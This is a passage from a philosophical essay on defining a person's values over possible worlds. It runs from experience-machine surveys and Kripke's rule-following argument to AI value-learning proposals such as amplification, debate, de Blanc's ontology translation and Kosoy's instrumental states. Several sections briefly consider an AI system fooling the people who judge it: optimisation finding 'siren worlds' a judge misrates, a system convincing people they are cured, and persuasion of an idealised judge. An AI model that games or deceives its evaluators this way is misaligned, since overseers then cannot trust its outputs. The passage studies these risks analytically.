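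A later experiment is closer to the case of the distant friend. Weijers gave 140 American online workers a story in which they were offered a permanent place in a machine that contained no other real people, and 42% accepted. Another 101 people read the same story, but were also told that their family and friends had all moved into machines of their own and would never be in contact again. 68% of them accepted. Many of those who would otherwise have refused seem to have preferred reality because particular people lived in it.

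De Brigard still thinks the reluctance to connect has other causes. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) adds risk aversion to the list and points to users of Second Life, an online virtual world, who find meaning and fulfilment there. But these users know that Second Life is virtual, and the friends they make there can be real. Their maps are accurate on exactly the points where the person in World B is mistaken.

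### Why a hedonist can still prefer World A

According to *mental-state theories* of well-being, nothing can be good or bad for a person unless it affects their consciousness. The best-known example is hedonism, on which only pleasure and pain count. Another mental-state theory holds that people are better off when they believe they are getting what they want, which is close to V∘f with f as belief formation. On these theories, winning a Nobel Prize improves a life, but only through the winner's experiences. They imply that A and B are equally good for the person who reads the letters, and their defenders see nothing wrong with that.

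Shelly Kagan's deceived businessman is a possible counterexample to this view. One businessman has the love of his family and the respect of his colleagues. Another has exactly the same experiences, but everyone around him is pretending for personal gain. Most people think the first has the better life. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who defend hedonism, suspect that moral judgement distorts this comparison, because a life like the first also does some good in the world.

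Even if mental-state theories are right, the person may still have a reason to prefer A to B. These theories concern what is good *for* someone, and people want many things besides their own good. The friend's misery in B is bad for the friend on any of these theories, and a hedonist can want to prevent it. The surveys deliberately set such wishes aside. Some respondents said that they could not enter the machine because they had responsibilities to others, or could not ignore a husband and son. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats these answers as failures to follow the instructions, but they are among the most useful answers as evidence about A and B.

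Defending V∘f as an account of everything a person wants requires the stronger claim that people only ever seek pleasant states of their own. Matthew Silverstein argued in 2000 that the desire for pleasure lies behind all other desires, so that even refusing to enter the machine is an attempt to secure pleasure. The encyclopedia's objection is that this relies on unconscious desires for which there is no proof. Suppose Silverstein is right anyway, and the person turns the forger down only because imagining the friend suffering while cheerful forged letters arrive is painful. What the present map predicts about the friend will still lead the person to make the visit, which gives the friend a 60% chance of recovering.

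## Letting an idealised thinker judge every possible world

If somebody showed the person in World B the forger's drafts, the person would stop believing the letters and start worrying about the friend. So perhaps f should describe a better-informed mind than the person's own. Let f(w) be what the person would conclude about w after reading a complete and true description of it and reasoning without mistakes. The description of B includes the forger, so f(B) contains a miserable friend while f(A) contains a happy one, and V can rank A above B.

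This version of f also answers the objection that f must accept any state of the world as input. The thinker reads about C rather than living in it, so it no longer matters that C contains no brain to form the person's map. Nobody has to condense the description into "your friend is doing well", because the thinker can take in the position of every particle. No such thinker exists, and perhaps none could, but the proposal requires only that there be a fact about what one would conclude.

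### Working out what "water" applies to

The philosopher David Chalmers developed the fullest version of this idea in an approach to meaning called *two-dimensional semantics*, and later in the book *Constructing the World* (2012). Chalmers wants to explain meaning and knowledge, not preference, but his theory provides a function from possible worlds to the things a person's words apply to, which is most of what f has to do.

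Chalmers uses *scenario* to mean a maximally specific way the world might turn out to be that no one could rule out by reasoning alone. A word's *extension* is whatever the word applies to, and its *primary intension* is the function that gives its extension in each scenario.

Suppose the thinker is given a description of our world that never uses "water" or any closely related word. It describes a clear, drinkable liquid that falls as rain and fills the lakes near the thinker, and whose molecules each contain two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom. The thinker concludes that if this description is true, water is H₂O. In a second description, the liquid looks and behaves the same, but its molecules are of another kind, which philosophers abbreviate as XYZ. The thinker concludes that if this description is true, water is XYZ. Repeating this for every scenario gives the primary intension of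 "water". The thinker doesn't need a definition of the word, only the ability to apply it when given the facts.

The approach has two dimensions because people can also think of the XYZ world as a way things could have gone but didn't. Because the water around us is H₂O, the lakes of the XYZ world then contain a different liquid that resembles water.

| | What "water" picks out in the H₂O world | What "water" picks out in the XYZ world |
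|---|---|---|
| If the H₂O world is actual | The liquid in the lakes | Any H₂O there, but not the liquid in the lakes |
| If the XYZ world is actual | Any XYZ there, but not the liquid in the lakes | The liquid in the lakes |

The primary intension is the diagonal from top left to bottom right. The top row is the *secondary intension*, where the actual facts stay fixed while the world under evaluation changes.

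A wish about World C needs both dimensions. If C is the actual world, "my friend" refers to nobody. The thinker must therefore use a description of the real world to identify the friend, then find the same individual in C. Strictly, f takes two inputs, f(a, w), where a is the actual world and w is the world being judged.

Chalmers rejects a different test, in which we put a speaker into the scenario and ask what the word would refer to there. The sentence "Nobody ever speaks" is true of a silent universe, but to test it this way we would have to add somebody to utter it, which would make it false. Transplanting the person's brain into C fails for the same reason. Chalmers instead asks whether the sentence follows from the description of the scenario, which need not contain anyone who could utter it.

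### What the description must contain

In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and could calculate everything else. Chalmers defends a revised claim, the *scrutability thesis*, that an ideal reasoner could work out every truth from some limited class of basic ones. If Laplace's intellect were part of the world it describes, it could never know that the world contains no such intellects, and it would have to be as complex as the universe to store every fact about it. So Chalmers puts the reasoner outside the world and has it work out what follows if the basic truths hold.

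The basic truths must be stated in a limited vocabulary, or the thesis would be trivial. If the description included the sentence "the friend is happy", the thinker would have nothing to work out. Chalmers's proposed list has physical truths, truths about conscious experience, truths about who one is and what time it is, and a statement that there is nothing else. Without that statement, the thinker could not rule out other people, perhaps suffering, whom the description had left out.

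The truths about conscious experience supply something much like the pain tag that Dai found missing from a list of particles. Chalmers doubts that anyone could derive these truths from the physical ones. Physicalists who disagree don't need to list them separately, but they still have to explain how to derive them. So Chalmers doesn't show how ideal reasoning could get from facts about particles to facts about pain.

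Chalmers also argues that the thinker needs no evidence beyond the description. If some further fact were needed, we could add it to the description, and the reasoning from description to conclusion would no longer need it as separate evidence. Heck objects in *The Frontloading Argument* that this move cannot establish that the conclusions follow independently of experience. The objection matters little for f, which still has an output even if the thinker has to draw on the person's own past experience to interpret the description.

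It would also be no surprise if f varied from person to person. The astronomer Le Verrier introduced "Neptune" as a name for whatever was disturbing the orbit of Uranus, but his wife might have used it for whatever he called by that name. In a scenario where an asteroid disturbs Uranus and nobody has ever used the name, "Neptune is an asteroid" is true in his sense but not in hers. Similarly, someone who knows a new pen friend only through forged letters might mean "whoever writes these letters" by "my friend", in which case the friend is the forger, who may be happy.

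Some scenarios settle neither a sentence nor its negation, and Chalmers treats the sentence's primary intension as indeterminate there. World D may be one of them. The thinker could know every copy and every merger and still find that neither "my friend is happy" nor "my friend is not happy" follows. f would then accept D as input but produce a map that lacks an entry V requires.

### Plus, quus and the limits of a finite mind

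The ideal thinker is supposed to be an extension of the person, so something about the person must determine what the thinker would conclude. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke presented an argument that nothing does so, even for a word as simple as "plus". He defined a function called *quus*:

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

Suppose somebody has never added a number as large as 57, so every sum they have done fits both addition and quus. Asked for 68 + 57, they answer 125, but a sceptic suggests that they have always meant quus by "+" and should have answered 5. What fact about their past makes the sceptic wrong?

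An obvious candidate is that they were disposed to say 125 before anyone asked. Kripke objects that dispositions are finite. At one digit a second, reading a number with 10²⁰ digits would take about three trillion years, so nobody is disposed to give the sum of two such numbers. A person's dispositions therefore fit addition no better than they fit a function that matches addition for every sum a human could finish and gives 5 for the rest.

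People are also disposed to make mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will add 68 and 57 by adding 8 and 7, writing down only the 5 of 15, and then adding 6 and 5, which gives 115. If dispositions determined what they meant by "+", 115 would be correct, because they would mean whatever function they were disposed to compute. We would rather say that they mean addition and do it badly, but to say that we must already know which function they mean.

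Both problems arise for f. World C is like the sum that is too long to finish, because the person's brain delivers no map there. World B is like the forgotten carry. *The Rule-Following Considerations* (Boghossian, 1989) gives an everyday example of the second problem. On a dark night, people will call a sufficiently horse-like cow a "horse". If a word meant everything people are disposed to apply it to, "horse" would therefore mean "horse or cow". By the same reasoning, "my friend is happy" would mean "my friend is happy or somebody has forged convincing letters", and World B would fulfil the wish. Consulting other people does not help, because a cow that can fool one person can fool 17,000 people just like them.

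Attempts to infer values from behaviour face a similar problem. Suppose the person visits the friend instead of staying at home. They may value the visit and choose well, or dislike it and reliably choose whatever they value least. Both hypotheses predict the same behaviour. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), by the decision theorist Abram Demski, discusses Stuart Armstrong's finding that preferring simple hypotheses does not remove this ambiguity.

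Asking about more choices helps only up to a point. Leonard Savage proved that a person's choices can determine their utility function, but his theorem requires the person to rank every assignment of outcomes to states. Just ten states and four outcomes give 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, assignments, many of which could never happen.

Armstrong responds that people often read each other's wishes correctly, so they must rely on some prior knowledge of human beings. This inference is reasonable, and that knowledge might let an observer reject the idea that people always choose what they value least. But the knowledge comes from ordinary cases, where people can usually check their guesses by asking.

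### How far a disposition can be idealised

Kripke asked how anybody could know what they would do if their brain were stuffed with extra matter. Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind, thought Kripke was asking for too much. Physicists know that halving the volume of an ideal gas at a fixed temperature doubles its pressure, although no real gas is ideal and nobody knows everything else that would be true if one were. Boghossian accepts the point. People can be confident that they would call any horses on Alpha Centauri "horses" if they travelled there now and survived, even though they would probably die on the way.

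The best defence of the ideal thinker is that we can be confident of one of its conclusions without knowing how a mind could read about every particle in C. If the description shows that the friend is healthy, enjoys life and is not pretending, the thinker will conclude that the friend is happy.

But some idealisations give a thing abilities it does not have. Boghossian points out that a tortoise would overtake a hare if it were much bigger and faster, but this does not show that it can. Nobody has a systematic account of which idealisations are allowed. Boghossian nevertheless puts the burden of proof on Kripke, who did not show that the idealisations needed for addition are of the wrong kind.

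Others think the defence fails. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, the sceptic's complaint is that the extended dispositions do not exist, not merely that we don't know what they are. *Rule-Following, Ideal Conditions and Finkish Dispositions* (2012) also argues that the idealised dispositions supposed to constitute meaning addition do not exist.

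For f, much depends on how far the thinker differs from the person. Giving the person more time and memory to read about the friend seems like a minor idealisation, similar to ignoring the small forces between gas molecules. Replacing the person's sense of what deserves pity seems more like substituting a different thinker. Reading about every particle in a universe probably takes more than extra time, so it falls somewhere between the two.

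Mistakes are harder to idealise away. A theory of meaning based on ideal dispositions has to describe conditions O such that, for a subject S and a concept R,

if O holds, S judges that x is R if and only if x is R.

Fred Dretske proposed that O be the conditions under which S first learned the concept. Others have proposed the conditions in which S's mind works as it evolved to. Boghossian argues that no account of O can both exclude every error and avoid relying on facts about what S means or believes, which are the facts the theory set out to explain. Almost any belief can lead to a mistake when combined with others. Somebody may take a currawong, an Australian bird, for a magpie because they think all the birds nearby are magpies, or because they trust the Pope on everything and the Pope has called it a magpie. To exclude these mistakes, O would have to exclude an indefinite number of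 beliefs, and we cannot identify those beliefs without saying what they are about.

The phrase "fully informed and reasoning well" hides the same difficulty. Full information would expose the forger, but we can only call a step in the thinker's reasoning bad if we already have a standard for what the thinker should have concluded.

Boghossian argues that the sceptic's conclusion that people mean nothing by their words is incoherent, and that facts about meaning are real but can't be reduced to other kinds of facts. If that is right, the person's concept of happiness may apply to the friend in C, and the ideal thinker reports this but doesn't make it true. This keeps f but leaves it unexplained, because nobody could work out f from a description of the person's brain that omits meaning.

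In *Reference Magnets and the Grounds of Intentionality*, Chalmers suggests that a person's dispositions settle most cases and that something else settles the rest. This could be facts about what people ought to infer, or the greater naturalness of some candidate meanings, as addition is more natural than quus. On the second option, naturalness may overrule irrational judgements and settle cases that dispositions leave unsettled, but it never overrules informed and reflective judgements. Chalmers says that turning this sketch into a full account would take an enormous amount of work.

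Kripke's argument applies to all words, so it gives no special reason to doubt that people's wishes apply to World C. Anyone who is confident that they mean addition by "+" already accepts that something extends a finite mind's dispositions to cases it will never consider. But arithmetic is an unusually easy case, because practically everyone agrees that 115 is a mistake, and one simple rule gives the right answer for every pair of numbers. People don't agree on whether a mind that remembers two lives is still the friend, and no rule for deciding this is obviously the simplest.

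### Amplified values and siren worlds

In decision theory, the ideal thinker is a source of *amplified values*, the judgements people would make if they had enough processing power to evaluate their options properly. Demski notes that although it is easy to say that people cannot evaluate their values precisely, it is hard to say what evaluating them more precisely would mean. Researchers who want AI systems to act on human values have made several proposals. *Coherent extrapolated volition* uses what people would think if they knew more, were somewhat smarter and had grown up longer together. *Iterated amplification* uses the answer a person would give with help from other people, who are helped in the same way. In *debate*, the amplified opinion is whatever wins an idealised argument between AI systems in front of a human judge.

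One commenter on Demski's post found it odd to call ordinary judgements approximate if there is no exact value function for them to approximate. The commenter thought human values are fuzzy from the start and become precise only in special cases. If so, amplification would create some of the precision it seems to uncover.

Even a perfect model of a human judge would be unsafe for choosing between worlds, because the judge can miss things, as with Wentworth's unreported genocide. A *siren world* is one that looks excellent to the judge but isn't. The more worlds a system searches, the more likely it is to find and choose one. Suppose the judge gives at most 90 to any world it assesses correctly, but gives 95 to one world in a million because it fails to notice something terrible there. A system that picks the highest score from 100 random worlds has about a one in 10,000 chance of encountering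 a siren world. With the same judge, a system that searches ten million will almost certainly encounter one and choose it.

A thinker who took in complete descriptions would not overlook the terrible thing, but might still be vulnerable to persuasion. If a world contains a brilliant and dishonest orator, its complete description includes everything the orator said, and a thinker who remains recognisably the same person as before might be won over. Making the thinker immune would require a way to distinguish good arguments from merely effective ones.

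Armstrong has hypothesised that every bad world has some flaw that, once described to a human, would lead them to reject that world. If he is right, a systematic search for objections, as in debate, could protect the judge from siren worlds. A commenter on Demski's post connected this hypothesis to computational complexity. To be useful, an objection must be short enough for a person to check, perhaps through a series of questions and answers. The connection made Demski pessimistic, because people with enough time to reflect might identify morally important features of a world that no such checking procedure could verify.

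### Deferring to a model that tracks the thing better

Demski's own suggestion does not require anybody to read about a whole world. The main example is depression, which people talk about as if it were a single hidden condition that causes symptoms, but which many psychologists think is a set of problems that reinforce one another. Suppose humans could not understand this more complicated picture, while an AI system understood every link between the problems but had no single variable for depression. If people want the system to get rid of depression, how can it help them with something that does not appear in its model?

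The system should not try to convince people with depression that they have been cured. It could adopt their model, but then it would lose the knowledge that made it useful. Demski takes the perspective of the people who want help. They may not understand the system's model, but they can still form beliefs about whether its estimates track how depressed somebody is. Judged by those beliefs, the estimates should correlate robustly with the true level of depression rather than with people's own estimates of it, which the system could match by fooling them.

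People already trust experts in this way. Demski imagines a practising psychiatrist with a philosophy degree, a doctorate in psychology, and a Nobel prize for a theory of depression that has led to better treatments. You might well trust this psychiatrist's opinion about who is depressed over your own. Suppose you believe that the psychiatrist judges such cases correctly 90% of the time and that you do so 70% of the time, with independent errors. Before either of you sees a particular patient, you think there is an even chance that the patient is depressed. If the psychiatrist then says "depressed" and you would have said "not depressed", your own beliefs imply that the probability of depression is

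(0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) ≈ 0.79.

Demski therefore proposes that AI systems should pursue people's values using whichever models people believe accurately track what they care about. f is then a model the person trusts, and it need not resemble the one in the person's head. In World B, f might be the model held by an investigator who has visited the friend, whom the person would trust over the letters if they knew about both. For World C, the person can decide today whose account of the friend's life to believe, so nobody in C has to form a map.

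Someone who wrongly believes that a quack is right 90% of the time will do the same calculation and get the same 79%. The proposal also refers to the true level of depression, but the original problem was that this phrase may not describe any single thing. Demski accepts that what counts as tracking such a variable more accurately is partly up to us. By people's own standards, the system might even have to drop "depression" and restate their values in other terms, much as people who stopped believing in ancestral ghosts might want help deciding which of their duties to keep.

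Deference is less useful in World D. An expert on copied minds could count the friend's copies exactly and say how each one feels, but that expertise gives the person no obvious reason to defer to the expert about which copies the wish was about.

### When two ideal thinkers disagree

Dai worries that different ways of idealising the same person could give different answers, and that even a single method's answer could depend on the order in which the person hears the arguments. World D shows how answers could differ. Suppose the friend has a thousand copies, of which 997 are content and have exactly the same thoughts, while the other three are miserable in three different ways. Each content mind counts as +1 and each miserable mind as −1. A thinker who counts every copy gets 997 − 3 = 994 and judges that things turned out very well, while one who counts identical minds only once gets 1 −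 3 = −2 and judges that they turned out badly.

Both thinkers know every fact about D, and neither has made an arithmetic mistake. They may have started out as the same person. One first heard the argument that the same pain in two brains is twice as much pain, and found it convincing. This thinker later heard the argument that repeating a life adds nothing new, and dismissed it as a clever puzzle. The other heard the arguments in the opposite order and dismissed the one about pain.

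An ideal thinker could consider the arguments in every order and keep only the judgements it reaches in all of them. Ten arguments have 3,628,800 possible orders, but a thinker who can read about every particle in a universe could try them all. This procedure would probably still rank A above B, since it is hard to think of a sound argument that would make the person indifferent to whether the friend is miserable. In D, however, whether the thinker judges the result good or bad depends on the order, so the procedure would give no answer and V∘f would again be partial.

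Averaging the scores would avoid the gap. If half the orders led to 994 and half to −2, World D would score 496. But the average gives more weight to whichever method produces bigger numbers, and somebody would have to decide that this was fair. The person could make that decision, or choose one idealisation over the others. Their choice might still depend on which arguments they happened to hear first.

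## Translating values from an old model of the world to a new one

Translating between two models is a more modest project than getting from a complete world state to a person's map in one step, as an ideal thinker must. When an agent replaces its model of the world, its programmers may be able to read both the old model and the new one. Suppose they can write a function φ that takes each state of the new model to a state of the old one. The agent's utility function, U, already scores the old states, so U∘φ scores the new ones. This is composition again, with φ in place of f. φ connects the new model to the old one, not to the world itself, but if the new model is accurate, φ serves much of the purpose f was meant to serve.

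The first worked-out procedure for finding φ came from de Blanc, whose classical agent lost track of its temperature goal when it learned quantum physics. De Blanc hoped a programmer could define a utility function on one simple ontology and use a procedure to translate it to a family of others before switching the agent on.

### Two models that simulate each other

De Blanc's procedure applies to finite state models. At each time step the agent acts, the model moves to one of a finite number of hidden states, and that state produces a sensor reading. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. Another matrix, A, gives the probability of each reading in each state. Subscript 0 marks the old model and subscript 1 the new one.

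φ is a matrix of probabilities too. It may read a new state as 70% one old state and 30% another, in which case U∘φ takes the average of the two old utilities, weighted accordingly.

De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names the programmers gave the states. If the models are *isomorphic*, meaning that some one-to-one matching of their states preserves every transition and every reading, φ should be such a matching. If they are nearly isomorphic, φ should be close to such a matching. The requirement for nearly isomorphic models matters most, because an agent has no reason to switch between isomorphic ones. De Blanc expects it to apply widely, reasoning that two models of the same reality should both resemble that reality and therefore each other. This is doubtful for the temperature example, because a classical and a quantum model of a room may predict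 almost the same thermometer readings but have hidden states with little in common.

To measure how close φ comes to an isomorphism, de Blanc adds a matrix φ⁻¹ that goes from old states to new ones. Despite its name, it need not be an exact inverse. The test then uses *bisimulation*, an idea from computer science: each model should be able to simulate the other. Take a state of the new model, translate it into the old model with φ, let the old model predict the result of action x, and translate the prediction back with φ⁻¹. The result should be close to what the new model predicts by itself. The same should hold when the two models swap roles, and both should lead the agent to expect the same sensor readings. In symbols:

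φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ ≈ T₁ˣ and φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ ≈ T₀ˣ

A₀φ ≈ A₁ and A₁φ⁻¹ ≈ A₀

(The formula displayed in de Blanc's paper has an extra matrix in each sensor term, which the dimensions do not allow, but the prose makes the intention clear.)

De Blanc measures closeness by *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, which says how badly a probability distribution Q approximates a distribution P:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) · log₂(P(i)/Q(i))

The divergence is zero if P and Q are the same. If P is a fair coin and Q gives heads a probability of 0.9, the divergence is 0.5 · log₂(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · log₂(0.5/0.1), or about 0.74 bits. It is infinite if Q gives zero probability to an outcome that is possible under P. De Blanc treats each model's own predictions as P and the translated ones as Q, adds up the divergences for all states and actions in both directions, and looks for the φ and φ⁻¹ that minimize the total.

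### Four squares become five

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and it stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. It can sense only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to stand at the right end, so its utilities for the four squares are U = (0, 0, 0, 1). Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares.

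De Blanc's program begins with random matrices and keeps making small changes that lower the total divergence. It can get stuck where no small change helps, and it found several such solutions. The best of ten runs gave this φ:

| | New square 1 | New square 2 | New square 3 | New square 4 | New square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old square 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old square 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
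| Old square 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old square 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each column shows how φ maps one square of the longer corridor onto the squares of the old one. The end squares map to the old end squares, and the new middle square maps about half to old square 2 and half to old square 3. With U = (0, 0, 0, 1), U∘φ is the bottom row, (0, 0, 0, 0, 1), so the agent heads for the right end of the longer corridor. De Blanc considers this the most plausible answer, though one could just about argue for the square next to it, since the corridor turned out to be longer than expected.

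De Blanc does not try other goals. If the agent had wanted to stand on square 2, so that U = (0, 1, 0, 0), its new utility function would be (0, 1, 0.503, 0, 0). The old corridor had no middle square, so the agent had no preference about one, but under the new function the middle square is worth slightly more than half as much as the best square.

In the old corridor, square 2 was both one step from the left end and two steps from the right end, so nobody had to say which of these mattered. In the new corridor, square 2 is still one step from the left end, but the square two steps from the right end is now square 3, the middle square. An agent that cared about being one step from the left end should give the middle square a value of 0, while one that cared about being two steps from the right end should give it 1 and give square 2 a value of 0. The figure of 0.503 matches neither preference,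 and it doesn't express uncertainty even though it looks like a probability. An agent in the middle square knows exactly where it is, and there is no further fact about which old square this "really" is.

Such a figure can determine what the agent does. Suppose the agent can either stay in the middle square or take a gamble that puts it on square 2 half the time and at the right end otherwise. Staying is worth 0.503 and the gamble is worth 0.5, so the agent stays. But the corridor is symmetrical, so reflecting de Blanc's matrices from left to right gives another solution with the same total divergence. In the reflected solution, the middle square is worth 0.496, so the agent should gamble. The criterion gives no reason to prefer either solution.

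De Blanc observes that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the original information. This is roughly true for the old squares, which come back as themselves with probability at least 0.85, but not for the new middle square, which comes back as itself with probability only 0.276 and as each of its neighbours with probability about 0.36. Translation also makes predictions less accurate. A step to the right from the middle square leads to square 4, but the translated prediction gives square 4 a probability of only 0.36 and the right end about 0.50.

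De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large ontologies. If the spare-change robot's old model had 20 objects that could each be in ten places, it would have 10²⁰ states, and φ would need a row for each.

### When nothing matches, or too much does

Every column of φ must add up to 1, so every new state is treated as a mixture of old states and receives a value. φ is therefore total over the new model, which is what critics of the composition argument demanded of f. But a total function can still be a bad one, and this procedure has no way to signal that two models lack a match. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, a philosophy thesis (Pärnpuu, 2016), discusses the goal of finding one's sister when one turns out not to have a sister. If every state of the old model includes a sister somewhere, φ will map every state of the new model to a mixture of states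 in which she exists.

Pärnpuu argues that the term "ontological crisis" covers several different problems. The easiest is reduction, in which the old concept corresponds to a definite arrangement of new parts. Sometimes many different arrangements make up the same thing, and sometimes the two theories share no concepts. In other cases the level of detail stays the same but the context changes, as when pointing a finger is harmless in one culture and insulting in another. De Blanc's criterion is best suited to reductions that preserve a model's structure. It also produces numbers for the other cases, and the only sign that those numbers may mean little is a large remaining divergence.

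The opposite problem arises when too many matchings fit. Suppose both models have one state in which the friend is happy and another in which the friend is miserable, and whichever state holds lasts forever and never affects anything the agent can observe. Matching happy with happy and matching happy with miserable both give zero divergence. Even if the two models are identical, translating the agent's values from one to the other could leave it wanting the friend to be miserable.

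Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents, dealt with such cases in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* by treating states that no experiment could distinguish as the same state. She calls this an *instrumental state*, and it consists of how the environment would respond to every possible course of action. Any model that predicts the agent's observations determines the instrumental state, so a reward function over instrumental states applies in every ontology without translation. The agent need not see the reward at the time, as in Kosoy's example of Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates money to protect somebody in Africa from malaria. Kosoy proves that for any such reward, some experiment would give an unbiased estimate of it.

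This handles World B well. The person in B believes the forged letters, but a visit would go differently in B than in A, so the two worlds are different instrumental states and a reward function can rank A higher. The approach does not allow preferences about things the agent could never investigate. Kosoy compares such preferences to valuing the condition of a Flying Spaghetti Monster that makes no difference to anything. The comparison seems unfair to somebody who hopes that a person who vanished without a trace has had a good life. That life would make a great deal of difference to other people, even if the person hoping could never observe any of it.

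Death is harder to accommodate, because Kosoy's agents act and observe forever. One could add a special observation that arrives only after death, but everything after death would then belong to a single instrumental state with a single reward. Kosoy notes that a bodyguard robot designed this way would have no reason to step in front of a bullet for the sake of what happens after it is destroyed. The person who leaves money to a friend would also rank payment and theft equally, as under V∘f.

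### Reading every hypothesis through one ontology

In a review of *The Pointers Problem*, Kosoy proposed another approach that does allow rewards to depend on latent variables. She points out that a person is still learning and does not have one fixed model of the world. What Wentworth calls the person's model is better understood as a *prior*, a set of hypotheses, each with a probability. A utility function then has to make sense in every hypothesis, including those that turn out to be wrong.

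Her construction begins with an *ontological model*, which has a set of states, S_ont, and a reward function r that scores them. The model is deliberately underspecified. For each state and action it gives a set of permitted probability distributions over what happens next, instead of a single distribution. Each hypothesis in the prior is a refinement of this model. It has its own set of states, S, and its own more detailed laws, together with an *interpretation map*:

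ι: S → S_ont

The map ι must take the hypothesis's initial state to the initial state of the ontological model, and whatever the hypothesis predicts next must, after translation by ι, be something the ontological model permits. The reward for a state s is r(ι(s)), so r∘ι gives every hypothesis a reward function, as U∘φ gave de Blanc's new model a utility function. Here, though, nobody has to fit a translation after a crisis, because the prior excludes any hypothesis without an acceptable ι.

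The corridor shows why the ontological model has to be loose. Here the ontological model is the four-square corridor, and the agent starts at the left end. If the model specifies exactly what each step does, the five-square corridor has no acceptable ι. Counting steps from the left would match new square 4 with old square 4, but only old square 4 is at the right end. The agent could therefore never come to believe in the fifth square, no matter how many times it walked the corridor.

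Suppose the ontological model lets each step either move the agent one square or leave it in place. Exactly two maps work. Both match the ends with the ends, new square 2 with old square 2, and new square 4 with old square 3. They differ only in whether the middle square matches old square 2 or old square 3. For an agent that wanted to stand on old square 2, the utilities of the new squares are (0, 1, 1, 0, 0) under the first map and (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) under the second. The maps count as two hypotheses, but they make the same predictions, so no observation can favour either. If the prior gives them equal probability, the middle square has an expected utility of 0.5, almost exactly what de Blanc's program gave it. Kosoy leaves open how well an agent can learn when its hypotheses differ in ways that no observation could reveal.

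Kosoy also considers how an AI system might adopt a person's utility function. She thinks it should adopt the person's prior as well, so that the person would consider it rational to run the system. But if the system has the same prior and the person already acts almost optimally, it is unclear how the system could do better. Kosoy answers that it can have different senses and means of acting. For instance, it might have access to a programmable computer, which would in effect give it a richer set of hypotheses.

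### Looking for diamonds outside the universe

Fixing an ontology in advance can go badly wrong. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* shows this with an agent that wants to make as much diamond as possible. The goal seems easy to define, since diamond is made of carbon atoms, each covalently bonded to four others. But AIXI has no general way to find diamonds in its hypotheses, so the obvious remedy is to allow only hypotheses in which diamonds are easy to find.

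*AIXI-atomic* is such an agent. It has unlimited computing power, but every hypothesis it considers is a simulated universe of classical atoms, as a physicist might have imagined in 1900. Each simulation represents a carbon atom as the number 6, followed by a list of the atoms bonded to it. To measure the diamond in a possible future, the agent counts the 6s whose lists contain exactly four 6s. The example also gives the agent a simple rule for predicting what its camera would show in each simulated universe, which keeps the focus on the main difficulty.

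Our universe is not made of classical atoms, so AIXI-atomic will eventually see experimental results that classical atoms cannot explain. It cannot switch to quantum physics, because none of its hypotheses describes a quantum universe. The simplest remaining explanation is that its camera is connected to an enormous computer, made of classical atoms, that is simulating quantum physics. The agent then tries to maximise the amount of diamond in the universe outside that computer. It is not obvious what it would do, but it would not care about the diamonds around it.

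AIXI-atomic behaves exactly like an agent that believes in quarks but doesn't care what happens in any universe that contains them. In an expected utility calculation, a hypothesis doesn't affect the choice between actions if its probability is zero or if its utility is the same whatever the agent does. The agent that doesn't care about universes with quarks could be 99.9999% certain that the world consists of quarks and still base all its plans on the one-in-a-million chance that it doesn't.

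A sensible agent would conclude that carbon atoms had been nuclei with six protons all along, and keep making diamonds. Arbital calls this kind of revision *utility rebinding* and reports that nobody has a candidate formula for it. De Blanc's criterion is arguably one, but only for small models. An agent could need to rebind its utility function well before it discovers any new physics, because a more efficient way of representing the same physics would also remove the sixes that the old utility function used to identify carbon.

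One commenter on the entry thinks the diamond example misleads people. Because the goal is so simple, people are tempted to write the model of the world by hand, which the commenter considers a dead end even for diamonds. Whatever process taught the agent a concept could presumably also update it as the agent's model of physics changed. The entry suggests restricting the language of the hypotheses without restricting what the world may consist of. For example, if every hypothesis were a network of causes and effects, the agent could look for whatever causes pictures of diamonds. But this would fail if the best network simulated some other kind of program, because the diamonds would again be somewhere inside that program.

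### How loose the fixed ontology should be

Kosoy's construction avoids the crude form of this failure. One of her hypotheses can describe quantum fields instead of atoms, provided that some ι maps certain patterns in the fields to carbon atoms. An agent with that hypothesis in its prior could go on making ordinary diamonds.

Whether the hypothesis gets into the prior depends on how restrictive the ontological model is. Suppose a designer in 1900 had included in the model the law that carbon atoms never turn into anything else. Carbon-14 decays into nitrogen, so a map that counts every nucleus with six protons as a carbon atom would break this law. A map that left out carbon-14 would avoid this problem until the agent learned that stars and particle accelerators can transform the stable kinds of carbon too. Every natural reading of quantum physics would then be excluded, and the universe-sized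 computer would again be among the best explanations left.

The designer can reduce this risk by asserting less, but then more maps qualify. If the ontological model allows any state to follow any state, a hypothesis with eight states and an ontological model with three would have 3⁷ = 2,187 acceptable maps, since only the reading of the initial state is fixed. Some of these would count sand as diamond. A prior that favours short descriptions will favour the map that is shortest to write down, which may not be the one the designer intended. The corridor model that allowed a step to fail was loose enough to admit the fifth square and strict enough to exclude nonsense. That balance is easy to find when the corridor's true length is already known, but much harder to find for undiscovered physics.

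Kosoy and Alexander Appel raise a different objection in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a theory they published in late 2021. They consider giving each physical hypothesis a map into the ontology in which the agent's values are defined, but reject the idea because such a map is a *bridge rule*, which connects the laws of physics with something particular to the agent. Quantum field theory, for instance, includes nothing about any particular agent's camera, so an agent like AIXI has to add a rule that converts fields into pixels.

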